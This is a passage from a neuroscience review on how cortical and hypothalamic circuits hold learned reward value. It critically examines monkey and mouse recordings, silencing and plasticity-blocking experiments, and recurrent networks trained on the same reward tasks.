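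But inverted chosen value follows the same pattern, because chosen value is lowest around the switch and recovers as the new option yields rewards. The regression that defined the axis did not include action values, so it could not separate the two explanations. Activity along the choice axis fell steadily over the same trials, much as the value difference does in the table.

After the monkey first chose the new option, activity on the reversal-probability axis fell whether or not a reward came. This favours inference over an inverted value signal, which should have risen after an unrewarded choice because the new option's value would have dropped. The beginning of each block would give a cleaner test. Chosen value is low then because the monkey doesn't yet know which option is better, but the swap never comes that early, so high activity would point to value.

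The brain may well represent both the hidden state of a task and the values of choices. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that macaques track both in a reversal task, including changes in the hidden state. Both signals were prominent in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus around the time of choice, whereas hippocampal activity continually tracked the probability of a reversal.

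### Outcomes shift the population along one axis

To test whether the population added up outcomes, Kim and colleagues predicted its position on each trial from its position on the trial before:

x(k+1) = x(k) + R(k)

Here *k* counts trials from the monkey's switch. R(k) is the average change in position after a reward if trial *k* was rewarded, and the average change after no reward otherwise. Given only the position on the first trial, the equation reproduced the later positions well, and about equally well at every point within the trial. Failures generally moved activity up the axis and rewards moved it down.

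The good fit is weaker evidence for integration than it seems, because the equation has a separate pair of steps for each trial around the switch and would reproduce the average rise and fall even if outcomes had no effect. The opposite changes in activity after reward and failure are more informative, but there were exceptions. Activity rose after a reward on the trial just before the switch and fell after a failure on the switch trial. A simple integrator with one fixed step for rewards and another for failures would not do this, so the circuit must also use information about the monkey's change of choice, or about whatever caused it.

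### Still before the cue, moving during the choice

Between trials and during fixation, the population's position on the axis barely changed. When the pictures appeared, it moved rapidly, fluctuated and then slowly settled until the outcome. In a pure line attractor, the position should have stayed still, because the monkey received no new evidence about a reversal during that time.

Although activity moved during each trial, the average paths from successive trials kept their order. After a failure, activity followed a higher path for the whole of the next trial, up to the next outcome, and climbed more steeply towards the choice than it did after a reward.

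A circuit receiving this signal would still need information about the time within the trial to read the probability. If the rise at the cue is larger than the differences between trials, the population can be at the same position for a low probability at the cue as for a high probability before it. In the retrosplenial cortex of mice, by contrast, value could be read from the position along the value axis without information about how far the trial had progressed.

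Kim and colleagues then asked whether the still state predicts the path that follows. They trained a flexible regression model on activity from 500 to 300 milliseconds before the cue and had it produce the rest of the path up to the outcome. They used about half of the blocks in a session for training and the others for testing. The normalised mean squared error was 0.13, which they describe as 13% of the path's amplitude. If they squared the amplitude as well as the error, the typical error would be the square root of 0.13, or about 36% of the amplitude.

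The researchers also trained a control model on starting states shuffled among the trials of each block. It reproduced the general shape of the path, a rise towards the cue and then a decline, but not its height. The real model had a smaller error than the control on 86% of test trials; chance would give 50%.

Some of that advantage before the cue is automatic. Spikes were counted in 300-millisecond windows, so predictions for times before the cue share some spikes with the starting state. Predictions for later times share none, and they show that differences in height persist after the choice. This does not establish that the starting state causes the later path, because a slow drift in firing over the block, or a steady input from another area, would raise both.

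### Does the activity form a line attractor?

The contraction factor described earlier should be 1 along a line attractor. Kim and colleagues measured a factor below 1 from 2.5 seconds to 1 second before the cue, close to 1 during the last second, which includes fixation, and above 1 at the cue. They consider the early state compatible with a line attractor, but a factor below 1 along the axis, taken literally, is evidence against one.

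The result can't be read that literally, because the calculation subtracts the mean of each short interval. Suppose an ideal integrator holds a position of 0.3 on one trial and 0.6 on the next. Subtracting the mean makes both zero and leaves only the noise in the overlapping spike counts, which by itself gives a factor of about 0.93. A perfect line attractor could therefore have a factor below 1.

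A point attractor moved by synaptic changes would look the same, because 300-millisecond windows are too wide to show how quickly activity recovers. Activity held in place by a steady input from another area would also look the same. The factor before fixation can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rise above 1 at the cue is also ambiguous, because an input that pushes activity up faster and faster can produce it even in a circuit where small disturbances never grow by themselves. For example, if the position goes through 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, subtracting the mean and fitting the factor gives 1.11. The rise therefore shows that activity accelerates away from its recent average, but not that the circuit has become unstable.

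Two further analyses of these recordings could say more:

- **Carry-over between trials.** Some of each trial's position is chance variation that outcomes do not explain. In an integrator this should carry over to the next trial, because nothing corrects it. In a synaptic circuit it should mostly disappear during the pause. Slow drift in the recording would imitate carry-over, so finding none would be the more telling result.
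- **Recovery at different heights.** In the synaptic circuit, fluctuations fade more slowly when the stored quantity is large. Researchers could compare recovery on trials with high and low positions, using much shorter windows and a model that allows for spiking noise.

Kim and colleagues used chance variation for a different purpose, to relate two signals to each other. On the trial before the switch, blocks with unusually high activity on the reversal-probability axis tended to have low activity on the choice axis (slope −0.34), as expected if the reversal-probability signal pushed the monkey away from its old choice. But both measurements came from the same half second after the cue, and anything that made the monkey readier to switch in some blocks would also link them. Kim and colleagues tested causation only in artificial networks, and leave the question in monkeys to experiments that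 change the activity.

### New pictures bring new dimensions

Every block has one reversal, so the population can represent reversal probability along the same axis in every block. The pictures, however, are new to the monkey in each block. Bartolo and colleagues asked whether the population reuses the same directions when the monkey learns about a new pair.

They analysed six sessions, each with 12 picture blocks and 12 side blocks. For each block, they subtracted the population's average response when the monkey chose one option from its average response when it chose the other. They did this separately before and after the reversal, and for the first and second quarter of a second after the pictures appeared. This gave up to 48 difference patterns for each type of block. They then counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation in these patterns.

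Side blocks needed 14 dimensions and picture blocks needed 20. If all 48 patterns had been equally large and at right angles to one another, the number would have been 39, so picture blocks did not each have a completely separate space. Most of the gap between 14 and 20 came from the largest component, and without it the two types of block no longer differed significantly. This suggests that looking left rather than right produces much the same pattern in every side block, while picture blocks share no equally dominant pattern.

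Bartolo and colleagues also tried to decode choices in one block using the directions from another. In picture blocks, this worked worse than using the block's own directions, but still better than chance. In side blocks, accuracy fell little if at all, although the patterns for the two choices moved closer together. The researchers conclude that learning about new objects drives activity into new dimensions and so reduces interference. If the directions for two pairs are at right angles, a change in one pair's value doesn't affect the reading for the other. The monkeys never had to return to an earlier pair, though, so the experiment doesn't show that they kept the old values or that the separation helped them.

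The directions also changed when the odds swapped within a block, even though the pictures and the eye movements stayed the same. Two fixed axes could produce this change, so it doesn't show that the population recoded the values. Suppose that choosing picture 1 rather than picture 2 moves activity by (1, 0), and that choosing the better picture rather than the worse one moves it by (0, 1). While picture 1 is better, the difference between the choices is (1, 1). After the swap, with the same axes, the difference is (1, −1), which is at a right angle to the first.

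The same account would explain why some decoding carried over between picture blocks, because the blocks share an axis for a good choice and only the axes for the pictures are new. But the account must be incomplete. The patterns for the two pictures were alike when the monkey first chose them and separated only with experience, so the picture signal itself seems to grow during learning.

The monkeys chose better than chance by the fourth trial of picture blocks and the sixth trial of side blocks. An integrator with a separate line for each picture would have to form new lines within a few trials. It would be easier to store values in the connections from neurons that respond to each picture. Activity could then move in a new direction simply because the pictures are new. An integrator could also keep a general-purpose line and learn to connect new pictures to it, which would also require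 synapses to change quickly.

For outcome signals, by contrast, the number of dimensions that separated reward from no reward was similar in picture and side blocks. Directions from one block also carried as much information about the outcome in another block as in their own. This agrees well with the single axis that Kim and colleagues described, along which outcomes push population activity in every block.

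### A value held for three seconds

The orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate areas of the frontal lobe also carry value while a monkey waits for a reward. In the task used by Enel and colleagues, a picture shown for 450 milliseconds predicted which of four amounts of reward the monkey would receive. The reward was either juice or growth in an on-screen bar that the monkey later exchanged for juice. After a 1.5-second delay, the monkey had to move a joystick left or right as instructed, and the reward came about three seconds after the picture first appeared. Monkeys moved the joystick faster when they expected more, even though the direction was unrelated to the amount, so the expectation had evidently lasted through the delay.

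Almost three quarters of the 798 orbitofrontal units and a little over three quarters of the 315 cingulate units encoded value at some time before the reward. But only 7% of the orbitofrontal units and 10% of the cingulate units encoded it for more than half of the delay, and about 1% encoded it for four fifths of the delay.

When Enel and colleagues trained a decoder on all the orbitofrontal units, its readout worked across the middle of the delay but not during the picture or after the joystick instruction. They then searched for the group of units that gave the most stable readout, and projected its activity onto directions that separated values on average over the whole period. With an average of 107 orbitofrontal units or 71 cingulate units, a single readout worked from the picture to the reward, even while the monkey was using the joystick. They also searched for the group with the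 most time-specific code, and its readouts worked only near the moment of training. The stable and time-specific groups shared no more units than expected by chance.

Enel and colleagues tested both codes on trials they had not used to find them, so neither is just a result of overfitting. But a search for stability will favour stable units, and nobody knows which units influence a receiving area. The researchers also combined neurons from 44 sessions, so most of the selected neurons were not recorded at the same time, and the analysis could not include noise that they share in a living brain. The analysis shows that a stable readout is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish whether the monkey used one.

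### A change of axes between trials

Kimmel and colleagues found that stable and changing codes alternated in a more orderly way in the orbitofrontal cortex. To earn juice, monkeys had to hold their gaze steady for 4 or 6.5 seconds. They could change their minds during that time, so knowing what the effort was worth remained useful after the offer disappeared.

The axis for offer size separated large offers from small ones for only about 1.5 seconds. Information about the offer then continued on an axis for expected reward, where the offer's size made a difference only if the monkey had accepted it. While an axis lasted, the contributions of individual neurons were usually more constant than the smoothness of the activity could explain. For the expected-reward axis, the evidence of this constancy was clear in one monkey but doubtful in the other. A separate axis for the monkey's choice became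 stable after about 1.5 seconds. The monkey had usually decided by then, so this signal probably reflected the decision rather than caused it.

The monkey recordings differed most clearly from the mouse recordings between trials. Shortly before the monkey began to fixate for the next offer, information about its last choice disappeared from the axis that had carried it and appeared on another, nearly perpendicular axis. It stayed there into the new trial, until about the time when the monkey rejected most unwanted offers. Using separate axes would let a receiving circuit distinguish the previous choice from the current one. A decoder trained on activity during the trial would not detect the information on the new axis, so the memory would appear to be lost.

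### Why the findings differ

| Study | Area | What the monkey had to keep in mind | For how long | How activity carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Evidence that the odds had swapped | Several trials | One axis, with order kept during movement |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Dorsolateral prefrontal | The better picture or side | Up to 80 trials | Partly new directions for new pictures |
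| Enel and colleagues | Orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate | The reward a picture predicted | About 3 seconds | Stable and dynamic codes together |
| Kimmel and colleagues | Orbitofrontal | The offer and the monkey's choice | 4 to 6.5 seconds | Stable stretches with changes of axis |

The results from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex are compatible. Kim and colleagues fitted their axis to picture and side blocks together, so the regression captured what the blocks had in common and averaged away patterns specific to one pair of pictures. Bartolo and colleagues looked for those pair-specific patterns. A population can represent outcomes and reversals along shared axes while representing each new pair of pictures partly along directions specific to that pair.

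In the orbitofrontal tasks, a picture or an offer signaled the reward on every trial, and the monkeys had learned long before what it meant. They didn't need to carry a running value through the pause, so a change of axis between trials did no harm. In the reversal task and the two-spout task, the animals had to keep the same memory through many pauses and correct it slightly after each one. Keeping the memory on one axis makes the corrections simpler, because the same input can produce the same change every time. This is consistent with Hattori and Komiyama's finding that persistence was weaker in mice that needed to remember only their last choice.

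The brain area could also matter, but these studies cannot separate its effect from that of the task, because none recorded the dorsolateral and orbitofrontal areas in the same monkeys during the same task. Enel and colleagues made the only direct comparison between areas, and found that the orbitofrontal and cingulate codes behaved much alike, although value appeared slightly earlier in the orbitofrontal cortex.

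Time scale explains part of the rest, since a code that is constant within a trial may still change before the next one. Kim and colleagues used a single fixed axis, so they could have missed a second axis that carried reversal probability through the pause. Cross-temporal decoding between the pause and the period after the cue would show how much of the memory uses the same activity pattern in both periods.

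## Interventions in living brains

Recordings alone cannot show which value signals an animal uses to choose. Experimenters can test this by silencing an area, stopping its synapses from changing, or stimulating neurons selected for their contribution to a coding axis.

| Intervention | What an effect establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing an area | Behaviour depends on activity there at that time | Whether the area stores the value or only uses it |
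| Blocking plasticity in an area | Learning depends on that kind of synaptic change there | Whether other synapses store the value |
| Pushing activity along a coding axis | Whether the circuit keeps a new position | Whether the animal uses that position to choose, unless its choices shift too |

In the earlier three-neuron example, silencing would take the population from (15.8, 7.1, 15.8) to near (0, 0, 0), which destroys the readings for both the amber light and value. A worse choice afterwards therefore doesn't show that disrupting the value axis in particular caused it. It also doesn't distinguish a neural integrator from synaptic storage, because in both circuits the action selection network needs activity from the valuation network at the moment of choice.

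### The retrosplenial cortex

In their 2019 study, Hattori and colleagues silenced the retrosplenial cortex in five mice during the two-spout task. The mice carried a light-sensitive channel in their inhibitory neurons, so blue light on the area made those neurons suppress the other neurons there. In 5% or 15% of trials, the light stayed on from the start of the wait before the lick until the choice. In all other trials, the light fell on the metal bar that held the mouse's head.

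Silencing made the mice less likely to repeat a rewarded choice and less likely to switch after an unrewarded one. Past outcomes had less influence on the next lick, and the reduction was larger for rewards than for failures. The mice's side preference and their tendency to repeat choices regardless of outcome did not change, so silencing did not simply make them clumsy or inattentive.

The silencing light was on for only the two seconds or so before the lick, after the pause had ended. A mouse that still remembered its rewards but could not use them for that one choice would have behaved the same way as a mouse that had forgotten them. The experiment therefore cannot establish Hattori's claim, in UC San Diego's *Scientists Locate Brain Area Where Value Decisions Are Made*, that silencing "made the mice forget the recent history".

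Danskin and colleagues used the same method to compare three areas in the same mice, silencing one area per session. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex made the mice rely less on past rewarded choices, but silencing the posterior parietal or posterior premotor cortex did not. Since the parietal cortex also carries a clearly readable value signal, this is good evidence that choices need not depend on such a signal.

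Permanent damage, by contrast, had no effect on the use of past rewards. Hattori and colleagues destroyed most of the retrosplenial cortex in six mice and compared seven sessions before the operation with seven after it. Other areas may have taken over, or the surviving neurons may have been enough. The brain can compensate quickly. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found that silencing parietal cortex biased monkeys' perceptual decisions, but the bias faded over 30 minutes. A lack of effect after a lesion is therefore weak evidence that the intact brain does not use the area. Brief silencing on random trials leaves less time for such compensation.

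*Context value updating and multidimensional neuronal encoding in the retrosplenial cortex* describes a task in which mice learned which visual surroundings predicted reward. Inactivating the retrosplenial cortex impaired their learning of these associations, but they could still recall ones they already had. The surroundings might bring back a learned value through lasting connections elsewhere in the brain. The two-spout task has no such cue, which may be why even expert mice need the retrosplenial cortex for it.

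### The medial prefrontal cortex

The effect of silencing the medial prefrontal cortex has varied across experiments. In a 2018 study by Nakayama and colleagues, silencing this area changed mice's choice bias but left their use of past rewards intact. Hattori and colleagues contrast this finding with their retrosplenial result.

The 2026 poster *Photoinhibition of the medial prefrontal cortex alters decision-making during foraging behavior* reports that silencing this area changed how mice used past outcomes. The mice chose between two options with pauses of up to 30 seconds, and the researchers silenced the area's main excitatory neurons during the pause in 20% of trials. The mice then switched more often, chose the better option less often, and more often went unrewarded when they switched. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly recent events favoured switching.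 Silencing weakened the link between this evidence and the mice's choices. The clearest effect was that mice left an option when the evidence favoured staying.

This experiment comes closer to testing memory than the retrosplenial one, because it removed activity during the pause itself. The wide range of pause lengths would also let the researchers test the integrator model's prediction that memory for value gets worse with longer pauses.

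Activity just after the outcome may matter for a different reason, since that is when value has to change. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* concludes, from silencing on selected trials, that medial prefrontal activity after reward delivery plays a role in learning about rewards. In the same paper, silencing the secondary motor cortex made mice less likely to repeat their choices, whereas Sul and colleagues had found that lesions there made rats more likely to. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to the rats' task, in which the maze and baited rewards encouraged alternation, so their decision circuits may have used the same signal with the opposite sign.

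### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

If an animal learns from trial to trial by changing the strength of its synapses, preventing those changes should stop that learning. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested this in the two-spout task in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They used a virus to give neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need CaMKII for long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in their strength. The inhibitor prevents new potentiation but leaves earlier potentiation in place, so it should not erase what the mouse already knows.

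The team first checked the tool in brain slices. Stimulating a dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, normally makes it swell, but blue light prevented this. In the motor cortex of living mice, the inhibitor also suppressed spine growth over days of learning. These tests measured the structure of synapses, not their strength, although the two usually change together.

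In the main experiment, five mice had the inhibitor and five littermates had only a fluorescent protein. The light came on for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive daily sessions. The groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the richer side less often and gave less weight to past rewards. They still improved, but more slowly. Their neurons fired at normal rates throughout, so poor health is an unlikely explanation.

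Another five mice learned the task without light. Once they were experts, they received the light in every other session. Their performance and their use of past rewards did not detectably change. The light that had slowed learning over weeks therefore had no visible effect on learning within a session.

This result counts against one version of synaptic storage. In the circuit of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, a reward strengthens connections within the chosen group. If those connections were in the orbitofrontal cortex and needed CaMKII, the light would have stopped rewards from raising the chosen value, while failures would still have lowered it. The expert mice showed no such loss.

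The block may have been incomplete, since it affected only neurons that had taken up the virus and received enough light. If it removed a third of every update, a learning rate of 0.30 would fall to 0.20, a change that might be hard to detect clearly in five mice. Over 30 sessions, the same partial block could still add up to a marked delay.

After 30 days of blocking, the orbitofrontal population also coded value normally. This suggests that the tissue was healthy, but it seems to conflict with the idea that this plasticity builds the value code. The mice had learned something by then, so other forms of plasticity, or plasticity in other areas, may have built the code more slowly.

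### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Hattori and colleagues then silenced the same area in six expert mice. In about 13% of trials, they used red light to activate the inhibitory neurons on both sides of the brain, from half a second into the pause until the end of the wait before the lick. On those trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing the mice's choices. The mice fell back on a preference for one side, unrelated to recent rewards and drifting slowly over days, rather than choosing at random. Silencing only one hemisphere had a similar effect, and the side the mice preferred did not depend on which hemisphere was silenced. Five control mice without the light-sensitive channel showed no significant change.

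The experiments suggest that expert mice update their values through activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, whose connections slower plasticity has already shaped. The team had trained an artificial network that works this way, and the mice resembled it. But silencing the area would also impair choices if synapses stored the value, so the argument against synaptic storage depends on the plasticity block's lack of effect.

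The choices after a silenced trial reveal more about whether orbitofrontal activity is the only store. If it were, silencing it during the pause would erase everything the mouse had learned before that trial. The table shows how much of the influence of the last five outcomes would then return, assuming a learning rate of 0.3 and a mouse that keeps choosing the same side.

| Choice after the silenced one | Outcomes available since the erasure | Share of normal influence |
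|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 36% |
| Second | 2 | 61% |
| Third | 3 | 79% |

Hattori and colleagues report that the effect was limited to the choice immediately after silencing, and that the use of past rewards largely recovered on later trials. The mice therefore seem more likely to have kept the memory than to have rebuilt it outcome by outcome. The value could have survived in another area, such as the retrosplenial cortex, in synapses that do not need CaMKII, or in orbitofrontal activity that the light failed to suppress.

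Silencing the area only during the pause also reduced the use of past rewards, even though the area then had at least two seconds to recover before the mouse could lick. The synaptic circuit described earlier would have returned to its resting state within a few tenths of a second, so the next choice should have been normal. An integrator would have lost the value permanently. Neither result fits the simplest form of either model. The mouse may choose a side during the pause and hold that plan in its motor areas, in which case silencing would disrupt the plan but leave the memory intact. The area may also take longer to recover from silencing than it would in the model.

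The plasticity experiment leaves several kinds of synaptic storage possible:

- Some synaptic changes do not need CaMKII. Hattori and colleagues mention short-term changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases, which could happen fast enough to follow single outcomes.
- Synapses in other areas could store the value and send it to the orbitofrontal cortex as activity. The striatum is one candidate, because it receives both cortical input and dopamine.
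- Different areas could learn at different speeds. Hattori and colleagues suggest that even one area could combine long-term and short-term plasticity.

The recordings also suggest that regions beyond the orbitofrontal cortex are involved. The signals for total value and for the value of the last chosen side grew stronger during training, and their strength tracked how much the mice relied on past rewards. The signal for the value difference showed neither pattern, even though that difference determines the choice in the learning rule.

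Other tasks depend less on the orbitofrontal cortex. *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning* reports that inactivating CA1, part of the hippocampus, slowed value learning in mice by about 20%, while inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex had no significant effect on the learning rate. This need not conflict with the results above, because a mouse could update its values at the normal rate but use them less when choosing, which would be a change in β rather than α in the learning rule.

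### Pushing activity along a line in the hypothalamus

Researchers have shifted neural activity along a suspected line attractor in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control aggression and mating. These experiments concern an aggressive or affective state and do not test whether a line attractor stores learned reward value.

In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues fitted a dynamical model to recordings from male mice during aggressive encounters. Activity moved along an approximate line as aggression became more intense. The recordings could not show whether the activity persisted by itself or another area was driving it.

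Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating chosen neurons. The method requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting. Many of the neurons active during fighting are also active when a mouse watches other mice fight, so the team recorded from head-fixed mice as they watched fights. Their model separated a slow direction, along the line, from a fast direction at a right angle to it. After removing the fighting mice, the team used a focused laser to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

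Pulses to neurons that contributed most to the slow direction moved the population's activity along the line. Activity slid back a little after each pulse but did not return to its starting point, so the effects of successive pulses added up, levelling off after the third. When the team stimulated neurons for the fast direction, activity left the line and soon came back. Both sets of neurons had the same fluorescent sensor, so slow fading of the sensor's signal cannot explain why only one set held its activity.

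The strongest evidence comes from combining the two pushes. The team first moved the population's activity along the line and then pushed it off the line. The activity returned to its new position on the line, whereas a single fixed resting state would have drawn it back to the original one. It is harder to rule out that the stimulation moved the resting state by changing synapses.

Activity also built up and persisted in unstimulated neurons that contributed to the slow direction, even when the analysis excluded all neurons within 50 micrometres of a target. Across eight mice, how strongly these neurons influenced one another accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly activity decayed. This supports the idea that a local network sustains the activity, although eight animals are too few to estimate the strength of the correlation precisely.

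The line was leaky, with time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds. A value circuit with the same leak would keep 89% to 97% of its contents through a six-second pause, enough for the two-spout task. In simulations, fast excitation could not produce such slow decay at the connection density the team measured, but chemical signals lasting about 20 seconds could when combined with fast inhibition.

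Slow signals would make the fine-tuning problem much easier. By the earlier formula, units with a time constant of 20 seconds need a feedback gain of only about 0.65 to reach a circuit time constant of 57 seconds, whereas 20-millisecond units need 0.99965. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides such as oxytocin and vasopressin may provide the slow signals in the hypothalamus. A cortical value circuit would need an equivalent source of slow signals.

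*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar line attractor in female mice, which appears and disappears with the oestrus cycle. It also tracks a motivational state, probably sexual arousal. Stimulation moved activity along the line without visibly changing the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, so the experiment showed that the circuit can hold a position on the line, but not that the position affects behaviour.

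### The missing test for value

The cortical experiments removed activity or blocked plasticity. They did not move a population's activity to a chosen position on a value axis during the pause and then track both that activity and the next choice. Researchers could in principle do this in the retrosplenial or medial prefrontal cortex with the hypothalamic method, selecting neurons by how strongly they code the value difference.

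Suppose the value difference is 0.29 and a push lowers it by 0.19, which undoes the effect of the reward in the first worked example. With a β of 5, the chance of licking left should fall from 81% to 62% if the circuit is an integrator, and stay at 81% if synapses restore the value. About 85 pushed trials and 85 ordinary ones, all starting from the same value, would be enough to detect that difference four times out of five.

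The activity might also stay in its new position without shifting the choice, which would mean the mouse was not relying on that area's value signal. If the activity returned to its original position but the choice still shifted, the push would probably have reached another area before it faded.

These experiments also don't settle the other questions on which the two models' predictions differ: how the timing and direction of a push change its effect, whether learning depends on choice signals reaching the valuation network, and whether prediction errors reach different neurons after left and right choices.

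## Recurrent networks trained on reward tasks

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, read every connection and perturb the activity in any direction. Several groups have therefore trained recurrent networks on the tasks that animals perform and examined how the networks store value. Researchers often say that such a network performs reinforcement learning. This can mean that rewards determine how the weights change during training, or that the trained network, with its weights frozen, still shifts its choices towards whichever option has recently been rewarded.

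The networks that Hattori and Komiyama trained on mouse choices adjust to reward from trial to trial, although reward played no part in setting their weights. If a persistent value code appears both in networks trained this way and in networks trained with reward, the task probably favours it. A code that appears under only one kind of training may be a product of the training method.

### Training by reward

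Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained recurrent networks in pairs. The decision network receives the inputs and selects an action at each time step. The value network receives those actions and the decision network's activity, and predicts how much reward is still to come. After a batch of trials, the decision network's weights change according to

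weight change ∝ (reward obtained − reward predicted) × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

One of their tasks copies an experiment in which monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. A correct choice earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and a premature one earns −1. If the value network predicts a reward of 0.7, a correct choice earns 0.3 more than predicted, and training makes that choice more likely in the same circumstances. A wrong choice earns 0.7 less than predicted, so training makes it less likely.

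The decision network uses the value network only during training, and can sometimes learn without it, though much less reliably. When the networks learned to choose between juices, the value network's activity resembled activity recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex. Song and colleagues suggest that such an area might be essential for learning a task but not for performing it. Learning and performance are harder to separate in the two-spout task, where even expert mice have to keep learning which side is better. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impaired expert mice in this task.

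These networks could not carry a value from one trial to the next, because their activity restarted from the same initial state on every trial. They stored what they had learned about the value of each juice in their weights, which makes them an example of synaptic storage.

Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that slow, reward-driven changes to a network's weights could enable it to learn from reward through its activity alone. According to Kim and colleagues, the network's activity in the 2018 simulation of a reversal task shifted gradually from trial to trial along its two main dimensions. Each trial lasted a single time step, so the simulation could not show whether the code stays constant within a trial.

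### How frozen weights can learn from reward

Suppose a small network receives separate inputs for left, right and reward after each choice. A reward should raise the value difference after a left choice and lower it after a right choice. No weighted sum of the three inputs can do this, because the reward input would need a positive weight in one case and a negative weight in the other. The network first needs units that respond to combinations of inputs. For example, one unit could switch on only when left and reward arrive together, and another only when right and reward do.

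These two detectors then feed a storage unit that holds the value difference, *v*. Once per trial it updates by

new v = 0.7 · v + 0.3 · (left and reward) − 0.3 · (right and reward)

This is the learning rule given earlier, with the learning and forgetting rates both set to 0.3. The table starts from the values in the earlier example, 0.50 for left and 0.40 for right, with β again set to 5 and no side preference.

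| Latest outcome | Detector switched on | Stored value difference | Chance of choosing left next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.10 | 62% |
| Left, reward | Left and reward | 0.37 | 86% |
| Left, no reward | None | 0.26 | 78% |
| Right, reward | Right and reward | −0.12 | 36% |

The subtraction in the learning rule comes from the leak, which removes 30% of the stored value each time. The connections stay fixed, and no unit represents a reward prediction error. A network can therefore behave as though it computes prediction errors without a separate signal for them.

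The leak also makes the memory easier to build, because the network doesn't need an exact line attractor. If a trial lasts four or five time steps, the storage unit can lose about 8% of its contents per step and still keep 73% after four steps or 67% after five. A cortical circuit made of 20-millisecond units would still need a feedback gain within about 0.12% of the exact value to keep 70% of its contents through a six-second pause. Success in an artificial network with short trials therefore shows that activity can implement the learning rule, but provides little evidence about whether cortical feedback can be precise enough.

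### A reward-trained network in the two-spout task

In their 2023 study of the orbitofrontal cortex, Hattori and colleagues trained five networks on the two-spout task, with the same reward probabilities and baiting rule as for the mice. Each network had 50 recurrent units that determined its choices (the actor) and another 50 that predicted reward (the critic). The left, right and reward inputs were active for one time step after each choice. The next choice came four or five steps later, so the recurrent connections had to preserve the information.

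Earlier networks of this type, including those of Wang and colleagues, used units whose built-in gates let each unit hold a memory by itself. Hattori and colleagues used simple units with an S-shaped response, so any memory had to come from the units exciting and inhibiting one another.

They also froze the weights for 500 trials at a time, then updated them using the whole session. In ordinary deep reinforcement learning, a network whose weights change after every trial can use those changes to track the better spout. Infrequent updates prevented this, so training favoured networks that tracked the better spout through their activity. The design therefore shows that activity can track the better spout when fast synaptic changes are unavailable, but not that a network with both mechanisms available would rely on activity.

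After up to 300 sessions, or 150,000 trials, the networks adjusted their choices to recent rewards much as mice do. Unlike the mice, they also learned to alternate between the spouts regardless of outcome, which earns more reward because of baiting. The networks therefore chose the side more likely to hold a drop on that trial, while the mice mostly favoured the side with the higher programmed probability.

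The team decoded the value difference, the total value and the value of the last chosen side from the networks' activity. All three signals grew stronger during training, and the networks relied more on past rewards in sessions with stronger signals. As described earlier, the value-difference signal in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex did not grow stronger during training, and it was not stronger in sessions where the mice relied more on past rewards.

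The mismatch probably arises because a mouse can draw on areas other than the orbitofrontal cortex to make its choice, while the network computes its choice directly from the actor's activity. A network that relies on past rewards must therefore contain a signal very like the value difference. Hattori and colleagues conclude that the strength of the orbitofrontal signal does not limit how much the mouse relies on the value difference. However, the decoders used all 100 of the network's units, including the 50 in the critic, which do not influence choices, so some of the growing value signal in the network may also have had no effect on behaviour.

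The coding axes also became more stable with training. In both the networks and the mice, the axis for each value changed considerably between neighbouring sessions early on, and less later. Sessions with similar axes had similar patterns of reliance on past rewards. In the networks, a large change in the weights would alter both the axis and the behaviour, so this link needn't mean that a stable axis produces stable behaviour.

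To imitate the silencing experiments, the researchers switched off a random 30% of the units just before the choice in about 13% of trials. The networks then relied less on past rewards and more on a fixed preference for one side, as the mice did. Unlike the mice, the networks had learned to use their past choices, and switching off units reduced their reliance on these too.

The network and the mouse may differ more after the silenced trial than during it. A network with frozen weights can store new information only in its activity, so anything that silencing erases can return only if the remaining units restore it or new outcomes replace it. The mice, however, seem to have kept the memory through the silencing. The similarity between the two on the silenced trial is therefore weak evidence that they store value in the same way.

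### Predicting reward can produce beliefs

The critic in these networks learns to predict reward, and prediction alone can shape what a network represents. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network to predict future reward when part of the situation was hidden. Its activity came to resemble that of a system with beliefs, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state.

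This makes it harder to classify a signal by what a network or an animal learned to do. In the monkey reversal task, activity that rises and falls around a switch could reflect the probability of a reversal or an inverted chosen value. An agent that has learned only to predict reward may still contain a signal for reversal probability, since knowing whether the odds have swapped is the best way to predict the next reward. A belief signal is therefore not proof that the agent was taught the structure of the task or had worked it out.

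### Networks that copy choices

Hattori and Komiyama trained their networks to match a teacher's choices. After every choice, the training procedure computed the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the teacher's choice. If the teacher licked left, a network that gave left an 80% chance scored 0.22, and one that gave it 30% scored 1.20. Training changed the weights to lower the score.

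The optimal networks were trained with the best choice on each trial as the target. They earned more reward than expert mice, and the learning rule fitted to mice described the networks' choices less well. The mouse-like networks were trained to imitate 50,472 mouse decisions. They earned as much reward as mice, and the learning rule predicted their choices as well as it predicted those of mice. Past outcomes also influenced the choices of these networks and mice in a similar way.

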